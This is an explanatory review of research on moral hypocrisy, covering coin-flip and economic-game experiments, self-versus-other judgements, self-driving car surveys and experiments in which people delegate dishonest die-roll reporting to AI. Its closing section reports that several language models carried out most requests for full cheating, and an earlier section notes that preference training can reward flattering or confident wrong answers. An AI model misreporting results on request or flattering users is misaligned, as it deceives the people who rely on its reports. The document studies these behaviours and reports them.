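It is doubtful that mirrors change behaviour. The effect of pictures of watching eyes will also remain doubtful until someone tests them on a large number of people who each flip a coin in private.

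There is no strong evidence that any of these methods makes people accept the result when they lose a private coin flip. This is partly because the experiments are small, and partly because many of them changed how people felt or what they were thinking about but left them free to misreport the result. A binding coin flip would remove that freedom, if people agreed to use one.

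## Economic games that offer an excuse

Lönnqvist's team combined a coin flip with the dictator game, in which one person (the dictator) divides money with a stranger (the recipient) who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but a meta-analysis of 41,433 decisions, cited in Caviola and Faulmüller's *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. Many economists took such generosity as evidence that people care about fair outcomes. Others suspected that some dictators give only because keeping the money would look selfish. To test this, they gave dictators an excuse by adding a feature to the game that let them take more without seeming to have chosen to. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) gave such features their name.

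An excuse, much like Batson's private coin, lets people act selfishly while still looking fair. Someone who wants a fair outcome has no use for one. If people are less generous when they have an excuse, some of their generosity without it probably came from a wish to look fair.

### Three excuses

Dana and colleagues first gave dictators a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 for each. The fair option cost the dictator $1 and gave the recipient $4 more, and 74% of dictators chose it.

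In the hidden-payoff version, the dictator still got $6 from option A and $5 from option B, but did not know which option was better for the recipient. Each was equally likely to be the better one.

| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets, if interests conflict | Recipient gets, if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Dictators could click a button to find out, for free, which column applied. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013) reports that 44% did not click, and that 86% of those took option A. Among the dictators who clicked and found that interests conflicted, 25% took option A. Overall, when interests conflicted, the share choosing the even split fell from 74% to 37%. The percentages fit a group of just 16 dictators, six of whom chose the even split.

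A dictator who picks option A without looking does not make the recipient worse off on average, because either option gives the recipient $1 or $5 with equal chance. But the decision not to look needs explaining, because anyone willing to give up $1 so that a stranger gains $4 should want to know whether they can, and finding out is free.

Dictators may have had innocent reasons for not clicking, such as laziness or impatience. Doing nothing may also have seemed acceptable, since people tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment that shares the original paper's title, removed these reasons by replacing the button with two folders. Dictators had to open one folder to see the recipient's payoffs or the other to keep them hidden, so both choices took the same effort. They collected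 their money from envelopes, and the experimenters never learned who had chosen what. About half still chose not to know, and when interests conflicted, 22% of choices were fair, against 78% in the plain game. But the study had only 27 dictators across three situations, so each percentage is based on about nine people.

Spiekermann, drawing on work with Weiss, raises a different objection. Some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know somebody will lose out. They would be following their own principle by taking the $6, though the principle is convenient when they could learn the facts with one click.

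In the two-dictator version, two people each chose between the selfish and fair options for themselves and a single recipient. If both chose selfishly, the dictators got $6 each and the recipient got $1. Otherwise all three got $5. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post on the experiment, describes the dictators as much more likely to choose selfishly than when they decided alone. The excuse is shared blame, although a recipient who gets $1 still knows that both dictators were selfish. The setup also gives a considerate person a small reason to choose selfishly, because insisting on the even split may cost the other dictator $1.

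In the timer version, a computer chose at random between the two splits if the dictator took too long, and the recipient could not tell who had decided. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that seven of 29 dictators let the time run out. Of the other 22, 12 (55%) chose the unfair split, compared with 26% in the plain game. In all, 59% of the outcomes were unfair, partly by luck, because the computer must have picked the unfair split in about five of its seven turns.

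If the seven who ran out of time waited on purpose, their choice suggests that they cared how they looked in their own eyes. A dictator who worried only about the recipient's opinion could have taken the $6 at once and let the recipient blame the computer. Waiting gave the same cover but paid only $5.50 on average, so those who chose to wait gave up an average of 50 cents to avoid making the choice themselves. Some may just have been slow, although Dana and colleagues had set the timer to give everyone enough time.

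Letting someone else decide can provide a similar excuse. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2007), in *Self-interest through agency*, compared principals who decided how much to share with principals who chose an agent to decide for them. They wanted to know whether people hire agents partly to get a selfish result without acting selfishly themselves. Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, lists this work among several experiments in which the chance to delegate led to more selfish behaviour. Delegating to a machine that accepts vague instructions could provide the same excuse.

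### How often people choose not to know

Most later research has used the hidden-payoff version. Wilful ignorance means avoiding easily available information about how one's choice affects other people. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results from 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of people avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when everyone was told.

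Wilful ignorance is therefore real and common, but its effect on generosity is less than half the 37 points of the original experiment. The two averages also give a rough idea of who avoids the information. If the people who looked behaved as they would have if simply told, the whole drop came from the 40% who did not look, and at least 39% of those (15.6 out of 40) would have been generous if told. Many of the others would probably have been selfish either way, and used the excuse only to feel better.

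Vu, the meta-analysis's lead author, suspects that moralistic language makes the problem worse, because people who feel their self-image is threatened have more reason to avoid learning how their choices affect others. This idea still needs systematic testing, but it might help explain why some moral messages backfire. Vu suggests making the ethical option the default instead.

Self-signalling models offer one explanation of why people would hide the consequences of their choices from themselves. In these models, which Regner traces to Bénabou and Tirole and to Grossman and van der Weele, people want to believe that they are not selfish, and they judge this partly from their own actions, much as an outsider would. Taking $6 when you know that it costs a stranger $4 is strong evidence of selfishness, but taking it without having looked is weaker evidence, because you can put it down to the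 situation. This fits Larson and Capra's dictators, who avoided the information even though nobody could link them to their choice. This protection is limited, because people who knew exactly why they had not looked would learn the same unflattering thing about themselves. Ignorance can protect their self-image only if they can believe that a reasonably decent person might also not have looked.

### Excuses when someone has trusted you

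Dictators owe the recipient nothing in particular, so Van der Weele's team tested whether excuses still work when the other person has done something to earn fair treatment. The study had 256 people. In one game, a player could send money to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner could return a share or keep it all. Half the partners had a timer that might let the computer decide for them. These partners returned money as often as those without a timer, and the computer made only two of the 256 decisions in the timer condition.

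In an experiment in Germany, Regner got a different result by adding a similar first step to the original payoffs. One player could take a safe €2 each or trust a partner to choose between the 5/5 and 6/1 splits. Without an excuse, only one of 16 partners chose selfishly. With a second partner to share the blame, nine of 20 did, as did eight of the 20 who chose before a timer ran out. When people played again in new roles, three of 16 chose selfishly without an excuse, and again nine of 20 did with a second partner.

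The results may differ partly because fairness cost more in one game than in the other. In Regner's game, the partner paid one euro to give the trusting player four more. In van der Weele's, the partner paid as much as the other player gained. People who return a favour at the higher price may feel a firm obligation, while some who do so at the lower price may only be avoiding embarrassment. Regner's groups were also small, so the 45% and 40% are rough.

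### What people call fair before and after they play

Games have several advantages over the coin studies. Participants divide real money, whereas Batson's had only a raffle ticket at stake. The pooled samples include thousands of people, although many single experiments are as small as Batson's. The experimenter also knows exactly what the excuse was, and can measure its effect by comparing people who had it with people who didn't. When people flip a coin in private, researchers can only estimate how many cheated.

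But most games don't ask players to say what is right, which is the step that makes the coin studies about hypocrisy. A dictator who takes $6 has never said that $5 each was the right thing to do, so they haven't broken a stated principle. The fall in generosity shows only that appearances matter to them.

Rustichini and Villeval (2014), in *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, invited 83 students in Lyon, France, to two sessions at least a week apart. In the first, the students marked on a scale which shares of the money it would be fair for a dictator to give, and said how much they would give in that role. They did not know that they would later play for money. In the second session, they played for money and then marked the fair shares again.

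The students who became dictators had said they would give 26.6% on average, but they gave 17.8%. Six of the 41 had said they would give nothing, and 14 gave nothing. The smallest gift they considered fair also fell, from an average of 22% before playing to 15.8% afterwards, so the average gift was too small by their earlier standard but large enough by their later one.

This did not happen in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. Students had said they would offer 34.3% and offered 35%, and what they called fair did not change significantly. Their first answers already took into account the risk that a selfish offer would be rejected.

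The lowered standard resembles Batson's 1999 result with the mirror, in which participants who had heard no fairness rule often approved of taking the better task. Rustichini and Villeval call the lowering moral hypocrisy, because people seem to bend the rule to keep a good opinion of themselves. This explanation is less certain because recipients in the dictator game also lowered their minimum, from 26.3% to 20.7%. Their drop was almost as large as the dictators', although they gained nothing by it in that game. Rustichini and Villeval think that playing for real made the dictator's power more obvious to both sides. Some of these recipients may also have been selfish in another game that day, since the researchers reassigned roles for each game.

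Comparing individuals gives better evidence. The further a student's real choice fell short of the promised one, the more that student lowered the standard. But a student who had answered generously in the first week without much thought might also give lower figures for everything a week later. A group that judged fairness twice without playing in between would have helped tell these explanations apart. The most selfish students didn't fully excuse themselves, because although they lowered their minimum a great deal, they had still given less than it.

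In an experiment by Konow (2000), which Spiekermann describes, pairs of people stuffed the same number of letters into envelopes, but the experimenters credited them at different and openly arbitrary rates. The person with the higher rate, called the dictator, then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Next, the same dictators divided money between two strangers with the same unequal rates. After Konow excluded people whose choices didn't fit his theory, 39% of the dictators favoured the stranger with the higher rate, though they had nothing to gain. A comparison group, who had only ever divided money between strangers, split it equally. The dictators seem to have come to believe in the rule that had benefited them, unless they just sympathised with the stranger in their old position.

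Whether people consider a coin toss fair can depend on whether they benefit from it. In an ultimatum game by Bicchieri and Chavez, which Spiekermann also describes, a proposer could offer a split of $5 each, a split of $8 for themselves and $2 for the other player, or a coin toss between the two. The toss favoured the proposer on average, and 81% of proposers called it fair, compared with 51% of recipients.

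### Hiding the size of the pot

People can also look fair by giving half of a smaller total than the one they have. In Ockenfels and Werner (2012), as reported by Spiekermann, 701 members of the public played a dictator game through a German newspaper's website. Each dictator had either 1,000 or 3,000 euros. Of those with 3,000, 7.6% gave exactly 500 when the recipient would never learn the total, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would. Because 500 is half of the smaller total, the difference suggests that about one in 20 dictators with 3,000 euros was pretending to have only 1,000.

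Tang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?*, let dictators lie outright about the total. A dictator with 14 units could say there were 10 and offer 5, which the recipient would take for an even split. The researchers had used a set of choices about dividing money to classify participants by whether they valued equal or joint gains or mainly pursued their own.

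In their first experiment, with 147 people, half the dictators knew that recipients would eventually learn the true total. The self-interested dictators in this group lied less and made fewer offers that only looked fair, but the shares that dictators gave away did not detectably change. The prospect of exposure also changed behavior in Batson's studies, where people used the coin more often when the other person would learn how they had decided.

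The second experiment, with 445 people online, added a reviewer who ranked the dictators' offers. Self-interested dictators made fewer falsely fair offers when the reviewer would see the true totals, and more when the reviewer would see only what dictators reported. An observer who checks only the reported numbers may therefore encourage people to falsify them. Dictators in the first experiment played with programmed recipients they believed were real. The amounts were small, so the results are weak evidence of how often people would lie for larger sums.

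### Picking the cheaper principle

Sometimes two principles conflict, and a person can satisfy one of them while giving up little. In *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game*, Barron, Stüber and van Veldhuizen (2022) put 144 of their 288 participants in this situation. Each decision maker privately drew a number from 0 to 10, reported a number, and received that many euros, while another person received the rest of the 10. They could report the true number, report 5 so that both got the same, or report 0 or 10 so that one person got everything.

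A person who draws 2 gets €2 by being honest, and a person who draws 8 gets €8. Either gets €5 by being fair and splitting the money equally. Among those with low draws, 47% split it equally and 14% told the truth, compared with 9% and 75% among those with high draws.

Participants may have picked the principle that suited them without deceiving themselves. Barron and colleagues had the same people play again for two strangers, with nothing at stake for themselves. If those with high draws had persuaded themselves that honesty matters more than equality, they should have kept favouring honesty. The researchers found no sign of this, either in the choices or in what participants said was socially appropriate. They concluded that people care about both principles throughout and give up whichever would cost them more money at the time.

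That is hard to reconcile with Konow's dictators, whose beliefs did seem to shift. Konow's participants could justify a larger share only by believing that an arbitrary rate of pay mattered, whereas Barron's saw two respectable principles labelled on the screen and could follow one of them without changing their minds. People may deceive themselves mainly when no ready-made principle justifies what they want.

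### Why it can pay to look fair

A person who openly keeps the better outcome invites blame. If they flip a coin first, an observer who sees only that they won cannot tell whether they cheated. Lönnqvist, Rilke and Walkowitz (2015), in *On Why Hypocrisy Thrives*, concluded that moral posturing creates this kind of reasonable doubt, which can deter punishment.

The coin flip gives cheats strong protection from punishment. If losers override the coin as often as they did in the larger studies with ordinary coins, about seven in ten claimed wins or more are honest. Even if every loser cheats, as seems to have happened among Lönnqvist's earlier coin-flipping dictators, half the claimed wins are honest. An observer who punishes everyone who flips and claims a win will therefore punish at least as many real winners as cheats. Observers who dislike punishing the innocent will tend to let them all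 go, so the cheats keep the money unpunished.

An observer might reply that real winners also deserve punishment if they would have cheated after losing, but that means punishing people for an intention nobody can see. People who took the money openly are easier to punish, although they at least told the truth.

Nobody could punish the participants in Batson's experiments, so fear of a penalty doesn't directly explain why they flipped the coin. They may have brought the habit from everyday life, where looking fair protects people. It protects them much better in a single decision than in a long series, because one lucky flip is unremarkable while an honest person would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

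## Ratings and surveys: one standard for oneself, another for others

A coin flip protects a cheat less when other people judge harshly, and people may judge a stranger more harshly than themselves. Psychologists have measured this double standard by asking participants to rate how fair or acceptable an act was. Survey researchers have found what looks like a similar double standard for machines, since many people want other people's self-driving cars to follow stricter ethics than their own cars do.

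### Rating one's own selfish choice and a stranger's

In 2007 Valdesolo and DeSteno adapted the task-assignment dilemma to compare such ratings. According to Northeastern University (2007), where both worked, participants had to divide an easy task and a tedious one between themselves and an anonymous person. They could use a random procedure or decide as they liked, and about 88% took the easy task without using the procedure. Jones (2011), in an essay on hypocrisy research, says the easy task took ten minutes and the tedious one 45.

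Participants who had taken the easy task rated how fairly they had acted, while others rated a stranger who had made the same choice. By Jones's approximate figures, the first group gave themselves 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so they didn't claim to have been fair. The second group gave the stranger about 3.

Valdesolo and DeSteno also tested whether people excuse members of their own group. Participants estimated how often various events happen, and the researchers then labeled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". Participants judged a selfish choice by someone with the same label about as leniently as their own. They judged someone with the other label more harshly than they judged an anonymous stranger.

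The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of a stranger could arise without a double standard. Everyone who rated their own selfish choice had made one, but the people who rated the stranger probably included some who would have acted fairly and who judged selfishness more strictly. This can explain only part of the gap, because only about 12% of people acted fairly. Even if 12% of the stranger's judges were such people and all gave the lowest score of 1, the others must have averaged about 3.3 to produce the overall average of 3, which leaves about three quarters of the gap.

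People also know their own reasons. A participant who took the short task because she had a train to catch may be justified in rating herself more favorably than a stranger whose reasons she can't see.

The study's small size is a bigger problem. It had 76 participants, or about 19 in each of four groups if the researchers divided them evenly. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is very large for psychology.

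### The 2024 replication

*Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated the study with about eight times as many people and did not replicate the original results. The Association for Psychological Science describes the replication in *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*.

In the first experiment, 610 online participants estimated numbers of dots and were randomly given one of two meaningless labels. They then talked in a chat room in groups of four that included both labels. Afterwards, either the participant or someone else assigned an 8-minute spot-the-difference game and 20 minutes of hard logic problems.

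The researchers excluded "altruists", who had willingly taken the harder task. The remaining participants generally thought that people with the other label had assigned the tasks as fairly as the participants themselves had, and as fairly as people with their own label. The 2007 findings that people judge an out-group more harshly than their in-group and more harshly than themselves therefore did not replicate. Only participants who identified strongly with their label favoured their own group.

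Excluding the altruists removed the self-raters who probably had the strictest standards. That should have made it easier to find that people were lenient with themselves, but the gap still did not appear. However, the replication had a shorter dull task, and participants had just chatted with members of both groups. Both changes may have made them less inclined to resent an out-group member's selfishness.

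The second experiment used real political groups, with 606 Americans split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Participants thought members of the other party had assigned the tasks less fairly than members of their own, and the difference did not depend significantly on how strongly they supported their party. When Robertson and colleagues combined the two experiments, people again judged their own group to be fairer. They called the evidence for hypocrisy between groups mixed. People probably excuse their own side when the groups are real opponents, but it's doubtful that a trivial label is enough to make them do so.

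People do seem to excuse themselves when they rate described misdeeds. Pu, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *Seemingly Moral, But Isn't*, asked 885 people in China to rate three transgressions, committed either by themselves or by others. Participants found their own more acceptable, and the difference was larger among people who considered being moral central to who they are. In a second study, 660 people first copied out either moral or neutral words and used some of them in a short story about themselves, and the moral words widened the gap.

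Pu and colleagues' third study was less convincing. In it, 344 people selected for their strong moral identity decided how much of 15 yuan to take for themselves or for someone else, with the rest donated. They took more for themselves, except after an exercise that encouraged them to learn from their past immoral behaviour. The researchers treated the difference as a double standard, but the participants may have taken more for themselves simply because they wanted the money.

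### Blaming others for choices one makes oneself

Researchers can also compare what a person does with how harshly she blames others for doing the same. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, 61 people chose between more money for themselves with more electric shocks for a stranger, and less money with fewer shocks. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was for someone to take the harmful option in each of these choices, without knowing that they had faced the same choices themselves.

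For each choice, the researchers multiplied the blame a participant assigned by the estimated probability that she would have taken the harmful option herself, then added up the results. By this measure, 97% of participants showed some hypocrisy.

The 97% is less damning than it sounds, because the score is a product, which is positive whenever both of its parts are. Someone who would hurt the stranger one time in ten and thinks it slightly wrong gets a positive score. Almost anyone who sometimes fails to live up to their moral opinions would be included in the 97%.

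Participants never rated their own choices, so they may have blamed themselves as much as others. An earlier analysis of the same data found that people with higher scores felt more guilt and conflict while choosing, which sounds more like overpowered integrity than a double standard.

The 2025 paper added a task in which participants could squeeze a handle to earn money for themselves or for a stranger. People with high hypocrisy scores worked for the stranger less often, and squeezed less hard when they did, but were about as willing as others to work for themselves. The researchers suggest that people may sincerely believe in the principles they use to blame others but be put off by the effort of acting on them. Yet the gap in helping between high scorers and others was widest when helping was easy and well rewarded, which is where effort should matter least. This may be because most people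 were reluctant to help when the work was hard, which left less room for differences.

### Expecting more credit than one gives

People often suspect that those who do good in public are after a better reputation. In *People Are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*, Law, Wylie and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 2,511 people to test whether people expect the same suspicion of their own public good deeds. In the first three, some participants predicted how others would judge them for a public good deed, and different participants judged someone else for the same kind of deed.

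| Did people expect kinder judgement than others received? | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 (both judgements side by side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral goodness | No | Yes | No | No |
| Acting on principle | Not measured | Yes | Yes | No |
| Not seeking reputation | Not measured | Yes | Yes | No |

The gap was more consistent for motives than for how good the act was. Study 3 also asked people how they judged themselves, and their answers matched how they expected others to judge them. The gap therefore seems to come from who did the deed, regardless of who judges it.

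In Study 4, the same participants made both judgements together, and the gap disappeared on every measure. This fits Batson's idea that people protect their self-image by not comparing their conduct with their standards, since making both judgements together prompts that comparison. But participants may also have noticed that the researchers were checking for consistency. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* found a gap when the same students judged their own misdeeds and other people's, but the researchers put an unrelated task between the two judgements to hide the study's purpose.

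These results suggest that a manager who announces that her AI system will assign shifts by lot may overestimate how sincere her colleagues will think she is, unless she considers how she would react if one of them made the same announcement.

### Self-driving cars

The best-known survey evidence about machines concerns a car that must either hit pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of Americans on this question for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

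Participants were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy one. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. It was 19 for a car that minimised deaths, when participants imagined that it would sacrifice them and a family member.

In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, rating how moral each program was, how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and how likely they would be to buy it. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for buying it themselves.

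Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted to choose a car that protects them. A law could remove the temptation by banning cars that favour their passengers. But in the fifth survey, average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warned that a law might lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of cars that have fewer accidents overall.

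These answers are not moral hypocrisy in Batson's sense, because participants didn't pretend to be willing to sacrifice themselves. They told the same researchers both what was moral and what they would buy. Sie's distinction between duties and admirable conduct also explains much of the pattern. Someone who thinks self-sacrifice is admirable but optional can consistently praise the self-sacrificing car, be glad if others choose it, decline to buy one, and oppose a law that makes everyone buy one.

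Evidence that people's view of the right action depends on their own position is harder to explain this way. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, found that people's answers about what a car should do differed strongly depending on whether they took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. People tended to protect themselves even when the other option would clearly have saved more lives, although they leaned more towards saving the larger group as more lives were at stake. A fifth experiment found no sign that participants were distorting their answers to look good.

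In another survey, *Willingness to take responsibility*, participants learned which path a partly self-driving car had chosen and could decide to drive manually. When the car was going to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% took over, including 77.4% of those whose own intention matched the car's. This looks like accepting a fair rule while keeping the power to override it, as with a private coin flip. But people who take over don't necessarily save themselves, and some may have wanted to make such a serious choice themselves.

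Approval of self-sacrificing cars may depend on how researchers describe the accident. In Bonnefon's scenarios, it was certain who would die. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred a car to stay in its lane and brake by default, whether or not that gave the best result. It also describes the Moral Machine, a website that collected millions of judgements about such crashes. Saving more lives was among the strongest preferences worldwide.

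*All things equal*, a study of experts who work on self-driving cars, found that a few of them also favoured self-protection. One argued that human drivers are selfish by nature, so the cars should act the same way.

### Assistants that refuse or report their users

People seldom ask for loyalty when they describe the AI they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, more than asked for any other value, and loyalty came up only twice. Another 18% objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence their opinions.

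Users are less pleased when an assistant turns them down. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways a chatbot could refuse a request. Direct refusals got the worst reactions, and partly complying got the mildest. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people may prefer even a wrong answer to an admission of ignorance. Seeing the system refuse some questions did not make them think its other answers were more accurate.

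Developers train models partly on users' preferences, which can reward a confident wrong answer over an honest refusal. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) raises a similar concern about flattery, since users may rate a response highly because it agrees with them.

Asking for truth but rewarding agreement is not good evidence of hypocrisy. Unlike a participant who loses a coin flip and knows she lost, a user who gives a high rating to a pleasant wrong answer often doesn't know it is wrong.

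A survey would have to ask the same people two questions to detect a double standard: whether they want an assistant to refuse, report or overrule them, and whether they want it to treat other users that way. Evidence on this is scarce. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examined the published policies under which US companies refer users' conversations to the authorities. It left for future surveys the questions of whether users expect those conversations to be private and whether knowing about the policies makes them less likely to seek help.

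*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) has the closest comparison between oneself and others. Participants said whether they would seek out or avoid various services that use socially skilled AI, and whether they would be glad the services existed for other people. They supported the services for others far more than they wanted them for themselves.

This resembles the split over self-driving cars, except that nobody has to be sacrificed. People can be glad that night buses exist without wanting to ride one. Some of the difference between "good for others" and "good for me" may therefore have nothing to do with morality, and a survey about AI ethics should measure that part before calling the rest a double standard.

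### AI as a checker of moral compliance

People are generally reluctant to let AI make serious moral decisions, but they may trust it to enforce rules that humans have already made. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) tested this in five studies in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* Participants read about a company that had put either an AI system or a human executive in charge of checking its ethical conduct. The AI and the executive had the same training and did the same work.

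In the first study, 259 people were slightly more willing to buy the company's athletic shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). A second study, of 396 Australian students, found the same preference with milk and T-shirts. In a third, people rated a bank's arrangement at 5.24 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive. They also thought the executive had stronger ulterior motives (4.36 against 3.02), and this difference statistically explained part of the preference.

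In a fourth study, some participants learned that the checker had previously put profit before ethics. They still attributed weaker ulterior motives to the AI than to the executive with the same record (4.84 versus 5.34).

The comparison put the human, a company executive, at a disadvantage. Participants read that executives earned more when the company made more profit, so they had good reason to be suspicious. An independent human auditor with no bonus at stake might have done much better against the AI.

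An AI checker's lack of self-interest may also be a poor reason to relax, since the company chooses the system and writes its specification. An executive who would have ignored a violation can instead set a lenient threshold for reporting one. If observers look for ulterior motives only in the checker, handing the job to an AI could make a self-serving executive look more honest without making the company behave any better.

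Participants were also judging a company that someone else ran, so their answers are evidence that people like AI to check others, but not that they would welcome the same system checking their own expense claims.

### What a gap between two answers can show

Stated preferences are good evidence of which standards people are willing to endorse and where they expect to resist them. Admitting that they wouldn't buy the self-sacrificing car doesn't make people look good, so those who admit it are probably telling the truth. Answers that make people look good are less reliable. The students in Lyon, for example, gave away less money than they had said they would.

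Preferences may also change. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that their results came from the very beginning of a new public issue and might not last. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others for them. In the model, moral AI agents change how much people with different preferences gain from those dealings, and so how common each preference becomes over time, even if no individual's values change. A survey taken before such agents are widespread may therefore be a poor guide to later demand for them.

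A gap between two survey answers is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than ignoring the result of a coin flip. With a fair coin, researchers know what results to expect from honest people. Nobody knows how differently unbiased people would rate themselves and a stranger, since they would still know more about their own reasons than about the stranger's. Someone who ignores a coin flip also abandons a procedure she chose, unlike a survey respondent who praises one car and prefers another.

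A survey could come closer to the coin experiments by asking people to set one rule for every car or every assistant before they learn their own position. With cars, they could be the passenger or the pedestrian, and with assistants, the user who makes a harmful request or the person it would harm. The researchers would then reveal the position and let them change the rule. If people changed it mainly when it went against them, they would be acting like Batson's participants in 1997, who were more likely to accept the experimenter's task assignment when it favoured them. The survey respondents would still have only an imagined loss to avoid.

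## Experiments in which people instruct machines

In a few recent experiments, people had to instruct a machine whose dishonesty would earn them real money. Survey respondents lose nothing by praising a fair machine, so these participants are closer to a principal who writes a specification and stands to gain from the result.

### Rules, examples and goals

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, adapted the die-roll task that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had used in Zurich. Participants in the United States all saw the same ten rolls on a screen, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

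In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in different ways:

- Some wrote rules, stating which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- Some chose training examples from three datasets. In one, the reports always matched the rolls. In another they were sometimes too high, and in the last they were always six.
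- Some set a goal on a dial with seven notches, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Study 2 had 801 participants and gave those in the last three groups the option of reporting the rolls themselves. The results for people who delegated were almost the same as in Study 1.

| Who reported, and how | What a dishonest participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | 95% |
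| A program following rules | Write down a false number for at least one roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Pick one of the two dishonest datasets | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set the dial anywhere short of full accuracy | About 15% |

These large differences appeared in both studies. The 95% at the top is far higher than in Zurich, where students rolled a real die in private. Here the researchers could see every roll and so every lie, and the most anyone could gain by lying was only 25 cents.

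The lowest honesty rate, 15%, is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven notches counted as honest. Someone who chose a notch at random would look honest about 14% of the time. A participant who chose the middle notch may have seen it as a reasonable balance, but the researchers classed it as partial cheating. A dial with fewer settings might have produced a higher rate. The number of options can't explain the whole ranking, though, because about three quarters of the rule-writers chose the only honest set of rules out of 46,656 possible sets.

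The results held when Köbis and colleagues relabeled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", so unclear labels are not a good explanation either.

### Why a goal works like a private coin

Someone who turns the dial towards profit gets the extra money and can still say that she never told the program to lie, just as someone who overrides a private coin flip gets the better task and can still say that she flipped the coin.

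The program set a target total between 35 and 60, depending on the notch the participant chose on the dial, then changed reports at random until they added up to the target. Participants who used the dial never had to decide that a roll of 1 should become a 5, whereas those who wrote rules had to state that lie explicitly to get the same money. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction makes it easier for people to cheat without seeing themselves as dishonest. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) likewise argue in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* that the ambiguity of the dial and the datasets gives people a justification for cheating.

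When the researchers asked a separate sample what a machine trained on each dataset would do, the most common answers were right. Participants could presumably also guess how "maximize profit" would affect their reports. So the vagueness of the instructions seems to have worked as an excuse even though it left little real uncertainty, like the unopened information in economic games that offer moral wiggle room.

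The researchers knew exactly where each participant had set the dial, so unlike the coin, it didn't conceal the participant's choice. Choosing more profit also couldn't be mistaken for anything else. The dial lets people avoid an explicit lie, but it doesn't let them display their honesty.

Deniability also can't explain everything in the table, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even among people who wrote rules, and they had to spell out their lies. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop. Perhaps writing rules for a program feels more like playing a game than making a statement, or perhaps people thought that an experimenter who lets them enter any number doesn't mind which one they enter. The second explanation applies even better to a dial labeled "maximize profit". If it is right, some of the remaining drop from 75% to 15% comes from what participants thought was allowed.

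Study 2 offers a test of whether people look for an excuse or only use one they are given. The researchers predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whether they gave the machine rules, examples or a goal. This counts against the idea that most of the people who cheated planned their excuse, as Lönnqvist's dictators seem to have done. However, 25 cents may be too little to make anyone look for an excuse.

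### Agents that can refuse

People usually instruct modern AI systems in ordinary language, which they can also use with a human assistant. In Study 3, 390 principals wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent, and also did the die-roll task themselves. Another 975 people then served as human agents, with a financial incentive to follow the instructions they received.

Principals classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating. This is roughly the rate among people who wrote explicit rules, and far below the rate among people who used the dial. What principals asked of people did not differ reliably from what they asked of machines.

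The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, across this task and a later one about tax. In the die-roll task, three of the four language models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. When the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people and machines, the machines still complied and many people still refused, so the wording did not cause the difference.

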